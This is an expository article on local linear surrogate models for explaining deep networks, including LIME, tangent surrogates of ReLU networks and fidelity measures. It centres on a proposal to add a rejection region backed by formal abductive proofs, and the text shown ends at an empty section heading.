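# Local linear surrogate models with a rejection region for explaining deep networks

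## The proposal and the ideas it combines

A local linear surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. Analysts use surrogates to explain the decisions of deep neural networks, which have too many layers of learned weights for anyone to interpret directly.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with such a network. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes a suitable applicant, a 30-year-old woman with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history, whom the network approves. To explain the approval to her, an analyst makes a few thousand slightly altered copies of her application, runs them through the network, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the resulting scores. If her loan history gets the largest weight and her age the smallest, the ranking is clear but may be wrong. The weighted sum is a different model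 from the network, and the weights don't show whether the two agree for applicants similar to her.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, March 2026), by two computer scientists at the Instituto Federal do Ceará in Brazil, suggests a remedy in a few sentences about future work. The linear model would have a rejection region, in which it makes no prediction. Each prediction or rejection would then be explained by a proof that uses as few of the applicant's details as possible. The proposal combines three older ideas (the surrogate, the option to reject, and the formal proof of a model's output) and has the difficulties of each.

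### Imitating a network

Call the network $f$. For an input $x$, here a list of facts about an applicant, it returns a score $f(x)$, positive for one class (approve) and negative for the other (refuse). A score near zero means that the network barely leans either way. The input that needs explaining is $x_0$. The surrogate $g$ is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

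It only has to hold in a neighbourhood of $x_0$, usually a box in which each feature can vary by up to $r$ in either direction.

A weighted sum is attractive because it shows the direction and size of each feature's effect. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a customer whom a model offers a loan at 8% interest. From a list of important features, he would learn only that his debts and credit history mattered. The linear explanation shows that his low debts took 3 points off the rate and his short credit history added 11, so he can see which one to work on.

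All of this is worth having only if $g$ behaves like $f$. The word for that is fidelity: agreement between surrogate and network over a stated set or distribution of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures its absence as the average squared difference

$$D(g,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

where $X$ is an input drawn at random from whatever distribution around $x_0$ the analyst cares about. (Burger compares probabilities where this definition has scores, but the formula is the same.) A surrogate has no single fidelity, since the number depends on where the analyst looks. A fit that is good on average over a wide neighbourhood can still be poor close to the applicant herself.

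The formula also contains no facts about the world, such as whether past applicants repaid their loans. If the network has learned to refuse people from one part of town, a faithful surrogate will do the same, and it should, because that behavior is part of what needs explaining. Burger therefore insists on assessing fidelity and real-world accuracy separately. A surrogate can be faithful to a bad network, and one that predicts repayment more accurately than the network does is a poor explanation of it.

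Koriche and colleagues trained small neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten inputs from each with LIME, a widely used program for fitting local linear models, which they limited to five features. In all 160 cases, the linear model's value at $x_0$ itself differed from the network's. This is less serious than it sounds, because LIME doesn't require an exact match at that point and some of the differences were small. On outputs ranging from −1 to +1, the average difference was 0.026 on the easiest dataset and 0.783 on the hardest, where it is difficult to see how the linear model explains the network's output.

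The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that banks, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read in the first place. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, recounts her warning that approximate surrogates add another layer of opacity and possible error. The bank in the example now has two models it cannot vouch for, the original and the surrogate. Fernandes and Rocha's suggestion to keep the surrogate but have it signal where it is unreliable can be read as a partial reply to Rudin.

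### A model that may decline

A reject option is a rule that lets a model withhold its answer. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the theory in 1970 as a tradeoff between errors and refusals. A classifier that refuses doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes, but someone or something else has to handle those cases. In *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024) consider passing them to a second model or a human specialist. They argue that a specialist has less work to do when a refused case comes with the reason for the refusal.

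For a linear model the usual rule needs two thresholds, $t_-$ and $t_+$, with $t_-$ the lower:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{positive} & \text{if } g(x) > t_+ \\ \text{negative} & \text{if } g(x) < t_- \\ \text{decline} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The inputs on which the model declines make up its rejection region.

A made-up surrogate shows the rule at work. Scale income, debt and time in the current job to run from 0 to 1, and let

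$$g = 3\cdot\text{income} - 4\cdot\text{debt} + 1\cdot\text{time in job} - 0.5$$

with thresholds at −0.4 and 0.4. An applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.3 and time in job 0.5 gets a score of 0.6, which is above the upper threshold, so the model answers "approve". Raise her debt to 0.4 and the score falls to 0.2, and the model declines. At a debt of 0.6 the score is −0.6 and the answer is "refuse".

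The benefit of letting a classifier decline to answer varies a great deal between datasets. Fernandes and Rocha set thresholds for linear classifiers on ten public datasets by weighing the share of wrong answers against the share of refusals. On heart-disease records, the classifier declined 42% of the test cases and was right on 96% of the rest, compared with 86% when it had to answer everything. On the Pima Indians diabetes data, it declined about 1% and gained half a percentage point. On sonar readings, it declined 71%, which would leave most cases to a specialist.

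In these figures, a prediction is wrong if it disagrees with the true label for the patient or sonar echo, and the thresholds were set using the true labels in the training data. A surrogate is meant to match the network, so its errors would have to be measured against the network's predictions. Thresholds that limit misdiagnosis would not necessarily limit disagreement with the network.

### What the proposal asks for

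In their closing section, Fernandes and Rocha describe approximating a deep network with local linear surrogates that have a reject option. The rejection region could represent places where the surrogate "cannot faithfully mimic the complex model's behavior", or where the network itself is highly uncertain. Their method for explaining linear models would then run on the surrogate and give formal reasons for each answer and each rejection.

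The rejection region serves two purposes. The easier one is to mark inputs where the network itself is uncertain, meaning $f(x)$ is near zero. If the surrogate is accurate there, $g(x)$ is also near zero and falls in a band between two thresholds.

But a surrogate can be badly wrong about the network even far from its rejection region. In the made-up example, consider a neighbour of the first applicant with income 0.7, debt 0.3 and time in job 0.3. The surrogate's score is 0.7, which is a clear approval and far from the rejection region. Suppose, though, that the network has learned that a high income after a short time in a job often means a forged payslip, and scores this person at −1. The surrogate misses this because a weighted sum can't express the effect of that combination.

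The problem is general because $g$ is linear. The inputs whose scores fall between two fixed thresholds form a slab between two parallel planes, but a network's problem areas can lie anywhere. Fernandes and Rocha write that the surrogate's rejection region "can be designed" to cover these areas, but they don't give a design. In their introduction they say, more tentatively, that inputs in that region "might correspond" to areas where the original model is uncertain. I don't think this defeats the idea, but someone still has to work out how to design the region, which is the most important part.

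The proofs are the other half of the proposal. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees a model's output whatever the remaining features are, and none of these values can be dropped without losing the guarantee. For the applicant described at the start, Queiroz and colleagues give "good loan history, employed" as a possible explanation. With those two facts fixed, the network approves her at any income and any age in the permitted ranges. Their method works directly on the network, without a surrogate. It translates every unit into linear constraints and uses a solver to look for a counterexample, but the computation becomes impractical as networks grow. To reduce it, they divided the range of a feature into slices and simplified the network within each slice. This saved over 40% of the time for deeper networks on some datasets, but on smaller networks the overhead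 often cancelled the gain.

A linear model is much easier to reason about than a deep network because each feature adds a separate amount to the score, so the worst case can be found by addition. The proposal therefore replaces the network, which takes too much computation to prove things about, with a linear surrogate. The rejection region excludes inputs where the surrogate may not match the network.

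### What has been tested so far

The experiments in Fernandes and Rocha explain logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on the labels of the ten datasets. They include no deep network, so they don't test this trade-off. The linear classifier is itself the model being explained, so a proof that the explanation is correct for it is enough, and the two researchers reasonably saw no need to measure fidelity. When the linear model is a surrogate for a network, the same proof still shows that the explanation is correct for the surrogate, but not that the surrogate matches the network.

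The earlier study by Rocha Filho and colleagues has the same limit. It explains linear support vector classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary and are again trained on data. Rocha Filho and colleagues remark that the approach could easily extend to other models with a reject option, including neural networks. The group has therefore published proofs about neural networks without a reject option and linear models with one, but not yet about neural networks with one.

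The group's next paper, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, June 2026), did not do so either. It examines boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and measures how confident the model remains across all the inputs that an abductive explanation covers. That confidence is often low. On a dataset of spam emails, the model's average confidence in the positive cases being explained was 0.92, but the ordinary explanations guaranteed only 0.52, close to a coin toss. Requiring more confidence raised the guarantee to 0.89, and the average explanation grew from about 13 features to 19, out of 57. This matters for the uncertainty half of the proposal because it shows that a proof can guarantee the predicted class and still cover inputs on which the model is barely confident. The paper uses no surrogates and again leaves deep networks to future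 work.

The closest work from outside the group is by Koriche and colleagues (September 2026). They fit linear explanations to neural networks, requiring the linear model to match the network exactly at $x_0$ and to use no more than a set number of features. They also prove a bound on what they call relevance error, which is defined over all inputs to which the linear model gives the same value as it gives $x_0$. It is the average disagreement between the network's output on those inputs and its output on $x_0$. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is the probability that such an input gets the other decision. The bound links the linear explanation to the network, but only on average over a chosen distribution, not for every input. Their formulation has no option for the linear model to abstain.

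Related research does let a system decline because of its explanation. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti and colleagues (2025) object that existing reject rules consider only how well the model predicts and ignore the quality of the explanation. They propose learning when to reject low-quality explanations. They distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from whether it satisfies the reader, and point out that no one can estimate the latter without asking people. This kind of rejector can use a region of any shape, so it isn't limited to a flat slab, but it doesn't come with a short proof of why it refused.

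As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the full combination: a linear surrogate of a deep network, a rejection region meant to mark where the surrogate fails, and a formal reason for each answer or refusal. The parts exist, and several work well alone. Whether they work together depends on the answers to three questions. Is the surrogate faithful to the network around the input being explained? Does the rejection region cover the inputs where the surrogate fails, or only those where its score is near zero? If a few facts about an applicant provably determine the surrogate's answer, do they also determine the network's answer?

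## How a linear model is fitted around one input

An analyst can get a linear surrogate by running altered copies of the input through the network and fitting a weighted sum to the scores, or by looking inside the network and calculating its slope at the input. The two methods can give quite different weights for the same network and input. A made-up network with a single bend shows why.

### A small network with one bend

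Let the network take three features, each between 0 and 1, and return the score

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 0.45 - 3\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The input to explain is $x_0 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.3)$. At this point $x_1 + x_2$ is only 0.8, so the last term is zero. The score is $1.2 + 0.2 - 0.3 - 0.45 = 0.65$, which puts the input in the positive class.

The last term contains a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network has layers of these units, often thousands in total, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged, while a unit that is off outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's score is a single weighted sum of the inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. When a unit switches, the slopes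 change but the score doesn't jump. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of pieces, each with a fixed pattern of on and off units and so a fixed weighted sum. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes this division in detail.

The example has two pieces:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 0.45 & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 \le 1 \\ -x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3 + 2.55 & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

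The bend begins where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Starting from $x_0$, raising $x_1$ alone reaches the bend at $x_1 = 0.8$, and raising $x_2$ alone reaches it at $x_2 = 0.4$. Raising both by 0.1 also reaches it, so a box of half-width 0.1 around $x_0$ just touches the bend, and any larger box contains parts of both pieces. Past the bend, increasing $x_1$ lowers the score instead of raising it.

### Reading the slope from the network

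The tangent surrogate is the weighted sum that the network itself uses at $x_0$. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, give a short recipe for finding it: run the input through the network, note which units are on, delete the rest, and multiply the remaining weights together layer by layer. In the example the unit behind the bend is off, which leaves

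$$g(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 0.45$$

This matches $f$ exactly at $x_0$ and everywhere else in the same piece. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives the general formula and the linear inequalities that define the piece. Two applicants in the same piece get the same weights, which most explanation methods do not guarantee.

The analyst needs only one piece, which helps because mapping all of them is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that once a network has two hidden layers, even deciding whether it has more than one piece is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

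Networks that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs have no linear pieces, so a tangent only approximates them. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any linear surrogate around a point where such a network curves. The bound is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the neighbourhood's width, so the error shrinks quickly as the neighbourhood narrows but never reaches zero.

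For a ReLU network the worry is how far the exact match extends. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest bend:

$$\text{distance} = \min_{\text{units}} \frac{|z(x_0)|}{\lVert \nabla z(x_0) \rVert}$$

Here $z$ is the number a unit receives just before it applies the ReLU rule, and $\nabla z$ is the slope of $z$ with respect to the features. The example gives $0.2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.14. Real networks have far more bends. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the average distance stayed between roughly $0.4/n$ and $1.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of units. With 200 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.0075, in a space with 784 dimensions.

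Crossing a bend that close switches one unit out of hundreds, so the slopes may barely change. Sometimes they change a lot, though, and the tangent contains no information about the other side of the bend. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks for images have sharp transitions and sometimes depend on individual pixels, which makes their raw slopes noisy and hard to read. Smoothing the slopes over a wider area makes them easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the network.

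### Fitting to samples

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works over a wider area and doesn't require access to the network's weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier that will return a score on request. Applied to the example in its simplest form, it goes like this:

1. Make altered copies of $x_0$. Suppose two of them are (0.55, 0.25, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.2).
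2. Run them through the network, which returns 0.60 for the nearer copy and 0.65 for the farther one. The farther copy is past the bend, and the tangent would have given it 1.25.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to $x_0$. With the formula below and a kernel width of 0.3, the nearer copy counts for 0.95 and the farther one for 0.29.
4. Find the weighted sum $g$ with the smallest total squared error, counting each copy's error according to its closeness.
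5. Read off the coefficients of $g$ as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_0, z)^2}{h^2}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the altered copies $z$, $D$ is a distance, and $h$ is the kernel width, which controls how fast a copy's influence fades. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to forbid more than a chosen number of features. They picked the features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes minor coefficients to zero, and then fitted the survivors by least squares. Other users penalize large coefficients instead, a method called ridge regression. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) does this with 200 random samples per explanation and a kernel width of 0.1.

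The original LIME differs from these steps in a way that matters for the rejection proposal. Its surrogate takes yes-or-no versions of the network's features, such as whether a word is present in a text or a patch of an image is visible. For tables of numbers, the usual software cuts each feature into intervals, so that in an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) the user learns that "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important". A coefficient of this kind is not a slope. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that even when the explained model is itself linear, tabular LIME's coefficients are only proportional to the model's slopes, by a factor that depends on the kernel width and on how widely the samples spread.

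Masking causes a related problem. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that if "no" means setting a feature to zero, fitting the surrogate to a linear model returns each slope multiplied by the feature's value. They confirmed this on a linear model of life expectancy, where LIME failed to recover the known weights. In the three-feature example, the coefficients would be 1.2, 0.2 and −0.3. Setting features to zero also cannot raise $x_1 + x_2$, so all eight masked copies lie on the near side of the bend, and the fit would be perfect without revealing that the bend exists.

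The thresholds and boxes in Fernandes and Rocha's proposal apply most directly to a surrogate that takes the features themselves as input, so the proposal suits the version of LIME that keeps numeric features as numbers. Yes-or-no features, such as having a job, remain awkward. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that tabular data often jumps at such features, and that it is unclear what a linear approximation across a jump means.

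### What the fit finds when it crosses a bend

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, worked out what a sampled fit converges to. They drew samples from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on $x_0$, with a spread of $\sigma$ in every feature. Most of these samples already fall near $x_0$, so the fit needs no closeness weights. With no complexity penalty and enough samples, the coefficients are

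$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f(z))}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(z)\big]$$

which is the network's average slope over the neighbourhood. In the example, the slope for $x_1$ is 2 before the bend and −1 after it. If a share $p$ of the samples lands past the bend, the fitted weight is $2 - 3p$. For $x_2$ it is $1 - 3p$, and for $x_3$ it stays at −1. The table gives the results for several spreads, letting the formula for $f$ continue outside the range from 0 to 1.

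| Spread $\sigma$ | Samples past the bend | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Weight of $x_3$ | Surrogate's score at $x_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | none | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 1.99 | 0.99 | −1 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 1.76 | 0.76 | −1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 1.28 | 0.28 | −1 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 1.04 | 0.04 | −1 | 0.39 |

At a spread of 0.3, the weight of $x_2$ has fallen almost to zero because $x_2$ raises the score in one piece and lowers it in the other, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average. Someone reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters. The surrogate also no longer matches the network at $x_0$, where it gives 0.39 instead of 0.65. Averaging across bends is one possible source of the mismatches that Koriche and colleagues found in LIME's explanations. Forcing an exact match at $x_0$, as they do, removes the error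 at that point, but the slopes can still be averages across pieces.

The shape of the neighbourhood matters as well as its size. Sampling evenly from a box of half-width 0.2 gives 1.72 and 0.72 for the first two weights. A plain average of the slopes would give 1.63 and 0.63, because one eighth of the box lies past the bend. The fitted weights are higher because least squares over a box gives less influence to slopes near the edges, where the bend is.

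The tangent is no more correct than the averaged fit. Han and colleagues put both into one framework, in which the tangent is the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing. They also prove that when no linear model can reproduce the network everywhere, an explanation that is accurate over one neighbourhood must be inaccurate over some other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore treat the choice of samples as one of the assumptions that a study should report with its results.

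The tangent is more practical for designing a rejection region, though, because its errors begin at the border of its linear piece. The averaged fit has errors throughout the neighbourhood, including right around $x_0$, so there is no obvious boundary beyond which the surrogate should reject inputs.

### Choosing a width and living with chance

*Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of kernel width as still under discussion, and recommends a small width where the network's behavior is highly non-linear. The software's default for tables is 0.75, set "with no further explanation", as Gaudel et al. (2022) observe in *s-LIME*. When they reduced it to 0.1 on a dataset about wine, every coefficient became zero, probably because LIME penalizes large coefficients and, with a very narrow kernel, almost no sample has enough influence to outweigh the penalty. So narrowing the kernel doesn't reliably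 bring LIME closer to the tangent, although in theory it should when the fit has no penalty.

Narrow neighbourhoods also make explanations change faster from one input to the next. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to $1/\sigma$, on how much the weights can differ between two nearby inputs. In the extreme case of the tangent, two people with almost identical features on either side of the bend in the example would get weights of 2 and −1 for $x_1$.

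Repeated runs of LIME on the same input can also produce different explanations, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, points out. In ordinary statistics, such variation comes partly from noisy data. For example, *Locally Linear Generalized Single Index Regression* (Saidi and Kuchibhotla, 2026) uses local weighted least squares to estimate slopes from measurements with random errors. A network normally returns the same score for the same input, so the variation in LIME comes from the random choice of samples.

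In the example, at a spread of 0.2 with 200 samples, the weight of $x_2$ would typically differ from its long-run value of 0.28 by about 0.12. At a spread of 0.3, it would be negative in roughly a third of runs. Using 5,000 samples would cut the typical error by a factor of five. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 100 samples were enough to bring the fit close to the average slope on their three datasets, and that smaller spreads needed fewer. However, their networks were small and smooth, with at most 15 features.

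Inside a single piece of a ReLU network, samples fit a linear equation exactly, with no scatter. The example has three weights and a constant to find, so four samples determine them unless the samples lie in one plane. A fifth sample tests the result. If it fits the same equation, the five almost certainly share a piece, and if it doesn't, there is a bend somewhere among them. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, use such surplus equations to recover a network's exact local weights from its outputs alone. They stress that no fixed sampling distance is safe for every input, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to a border. The test also covers only the samples themselves, so all five can agree perfectly while a corner of the box around them lies past a bend.

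## How closely local linear models match their networks

Fitting a linear surrogate returns weights for any network, even one that is far from linear near the input $x_0$. To check the match, an analyst draws new inputs from around $x_0$, runs both models on them and compares the outputs. In published results, some surrogates match their networks almost perfectly and others do worse than a constant guess, and much of this variation comes from which inputs are used for the comparison.

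### Three measures

The squared disagreement $D(g,f)$ defined earlier is the average squared gap between the two outputs. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the output. An RMSE of 0.3 on probabilities means a typical error of about 30 percentage points.

Many studies report a local $R^2$ instead, which compares the squared disagreement with how much the network's output varies:

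$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match. A value of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output, and a negative value means it does worse.

The third measure is class agreement, the share of inputs on which $f$ and $g$ have the same sign. It is the coarsest of the three because, as Burger notes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label.

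All three are averages over $X$, so changing the distribution of $X$ can change which surrogate scores better. For the three-feature network with one bend, the tangent at $x_0$ has an $R^2$ of almost 1 on test inputs with a spread of 0.05 around $x_0$, while the surrogate fitted to samples with a spread of 0.3 has an $R^2$ of −3.9. On test inputs with a spread of 0.3, the tangent's $R^2$ is −0.15 and the fitted surrogate's is 0.60. An analyst who ran only the second test would choose the fitted surrogate, even though it gives $x_2$ almost no weight and the tangent is exact at $x_0$.

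Class agreement can't distinguish the two surrogates in a small neighbourhood. The network and both surrogates are positive everywhere in a box of half-width 0.1 around $x_0$, so both surrogates agree with the network 100%, as would a rule that approves everyone.

Where the network is nearly flat, $f$ has very little variance, so even small errors produce a low $R^2$. Squared disagreement has the opposite problem, since almost any surrogate looks good in a flat region. It makes sense to report both.

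### A good average with poor agreement at the center

Burger's November 2026 study measured how much a neighbourhood average can hide. It used two moons, a standard task in which a classifier separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and picked 50 inputs to which it gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each input, Burger drew 3,000 Gaussian samples with a spread of 1 and fitted a logistic surrogate, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Burger then tested each surrogate on another 4,500 samples.

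Besides squared disagreement, Burger reports Target-Model Skill, the improvement over a reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

Here $r$ is a constant, the network's average probability over the fitting samples. Over the whole neighbourhood, the measure is nearly the same as $R^2$.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of test samples | Squared disagreement | Skill |
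|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement in the region nearest the input was twice the overall figure, which averages the three regions by their shares and so gives that region very little weight. Disagreement is probably higher there because the network follows a curve near the boundary that the surrogate can only approximate with a straight line, while far from the boundary both models give probabilities near 0 or 1 and agree easily. Burger also tested whether the surrogates did badly because they had learned from the network's yes-or-no decisions, but surrogates fitted to its probabilities did no better, with a disagreement of 0.1093 in the region nearest the input.

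These conditions were hard for a linear model because every explained input lay on the boundary, the samples spread widely compared with the crescents, and the fit weighted near and distant samples equally. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have given a better fit near the center. The experiment therefore shows how misleading an overall score can be, but it doesn't show how well a careful local fit would do.

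The surrogate's error is still a concern for the rejection proposal. At the explained inputs, where the network was undecided, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. With an error of that size, a surrogate that rejects inputs with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 would classify an input on which the network was undecided.

### Neighbours who could not exist

Any fidelity score also depends on whether the test inputs are realistic. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numeric features in 250 people's records from the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records, making 5,000 noisy copies of each record. About 73% of the copies were impossible. Most had a negative capital gain or capital loss, though neither amount can be below zero. If a person has zero for both, the noise has an even chance of making each one negative, so about three quarters of that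 person's copies are impossible.

Preserving the correlations between features did not reduce the share of impossible samples (73.20%, against 72.86% with independent noise). Drawing samples from the 150 most similar real census records produced no impossible people. Preserving correlations did reduce the share of samples that were possible but very unlikely. In breast-cancer data, where a tumor's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, independent noise put 66% of the samples in regions with little data, compared with 12% when the noise followed the correlation.

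The share of impossible samples depends on how many features are at the edge of their permitted range, so the 73% does not apply to LIME in general. When Burger ran LIME's sampler on a different set of six Adult features, which left out the capital amounts, only 0.2% of the samples were impossible. Where the share is high, the surrogate learns mostly from the network's responses to loan applicants who can't exist, and a fidelity score computed from the same samples mostly measures how well the surrogate matches the network on those applicants.

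### Equal scores with different weights

Burger's last experiment changed only the sampling. The explained model was a random forest (many decision trees that vote), so the results apply to networks only by analogy. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME surrogates to several versions of the same local sample and scored the surrogates on the 50 most similar people in held-out data.

Shuffling all the columns of the sample, which breaks the links between features, barely affected fidelity, raising squared disagreement from 0.0064 to 0.0066. But it changed the feature with the largest weight for 20% of the people. Some of those changes are due to chance, since redrawing the sample changed the top feature for 8%. LIME's own sampler, which covers a much wider area, changed it for 90% and raised squared disagreement to 0.0172.

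Two surrogates can therefore match a model equally well but rank the features differently. Because the proposed proofs depend on the surrogate's weights, two analysts with equally faithful surrogates could prove different reasons for the same decision, and they could not use the fidelity score to choose between those reasons.

### Matching the network without its advantage

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines what a linear surrogate leaves out. Its linearity score $\lambda(f)$ is the $R^2$ between a network and the best single weighted sum over the whole dataset. The surrogates are therefore global, but the reasoning applies to local ones too.

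On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a linearity score of 0.92, high enough that most analysts would call it faithful. When Eshbaugh compared the models' predictions with the actual costs, the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.87, an ordinary linear regression trained on the costs reached 0.78, and the surrogate reached only 0.67. The 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed seems to include what made the network more accurate than linear regression.

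The surrogate predicted costs less accurately than the linear regression, which is not very surprising. Least squares chooses the regression's weights to predict costs, so no other weighted sum can do better on the same data. But the gap of 0.11 is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, it would imply that adding some weighted sum to the network's predictions could raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. Comparing the surrogate with the network is more useful.

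Eshbaugh's second example, California house prices, is more persuasive. He trained the network on the middle 80% of incomes and tested it on the extremes as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in the middle and in the richest tenth, but fell to 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle but better in the richest tenth, where the network itself was inaccurate. This reversal could not be detected from fidelity, which was the same in both places.

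### Would a curved surrogate do better?

If linear surrogates match networks poorly because networks are nonlinear, a nonlinear surrogate should match them more closely. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, tested this on eight tabular datasets, each with a network of four hidden layers. It compared the usual linear surrogate with a decision tree and a neural decision tree, which has gradual splits. The last column of the table gives its results for GLIME, a variant of LIME that keeps the linear surrogate but samples near the input, instead of sampling widely and giving distant samples less weight.

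| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree | Linear with GLIME sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
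| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The neural tree has a higher local $R^2$, averaged over the explained inputs, than the standard linear surrogate on seven datasets, and the difference on California housing is very large. On Ames housing, which has 80 features, the linear surrogate's $R^2$ is much higher. In a further test with networks of increasing depth, the linear surrogate's $R^2$ often fell below 0.2 at three or more hidden layers. The paper concludes that linear models fundamentally cannot follow deep networks, but its results for networks with four hidden layers on diabetes and Ames housing contradict such a general claim.

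The GLIME column suggests that sampling accounts for part of the problem. On breast cancer, a change of sampling took the linear surrogate from 0.53 to 0.83, past the neural tree. (If GLIME's test samples also lie closer to the input, its test is easier, so the comparison may flatter it.)

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, make it possible to separate the two effects. They compared LIME with LEMON, which is also linear but draws its samples inside a ball around the input, and with their own method, which uses the same ball and fits splines, linear pieces joined at bends. Their measure is RMSE on predicted probabilities. For a network with three hidden layers, the averages over their five medical, credit and wine datasets work out as follows:

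| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON (linear) | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 1.0 | 0.281 | 0.215 | 0.174 |
| LIME's default | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 |

The default width grows with the number of features and is about 2.7 for the 13 features of the wine data. At that width, LIME's average error is above 0.5, the most that a constant prediction of 0.5 could produce. Better sampling removes more than half of the error, and the splines then remove only another 5%. In the narrowest neighbourhood, the splines cut the linear error by about 30%, but that error was already small. The headline result of Shrestha and colleagues, a 32% improvement over LEMON, also includes two other kinds of model. The splines did worse than LEMON on the breast-cancer network at the default width.

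This is fairly good news for the rejection proposal. A linear surrogate with sensible sampling can be accurate to a few percentage points if the neighbourhood is small, and replacing it with a curved model would lose the simple arithmetic that lets the proofs run with little compute. The exception in these data is the breast cancer dataset, which has 32 features and on which LEMON's error was 0.115 even at a width of 0.1.

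### Language and image networks

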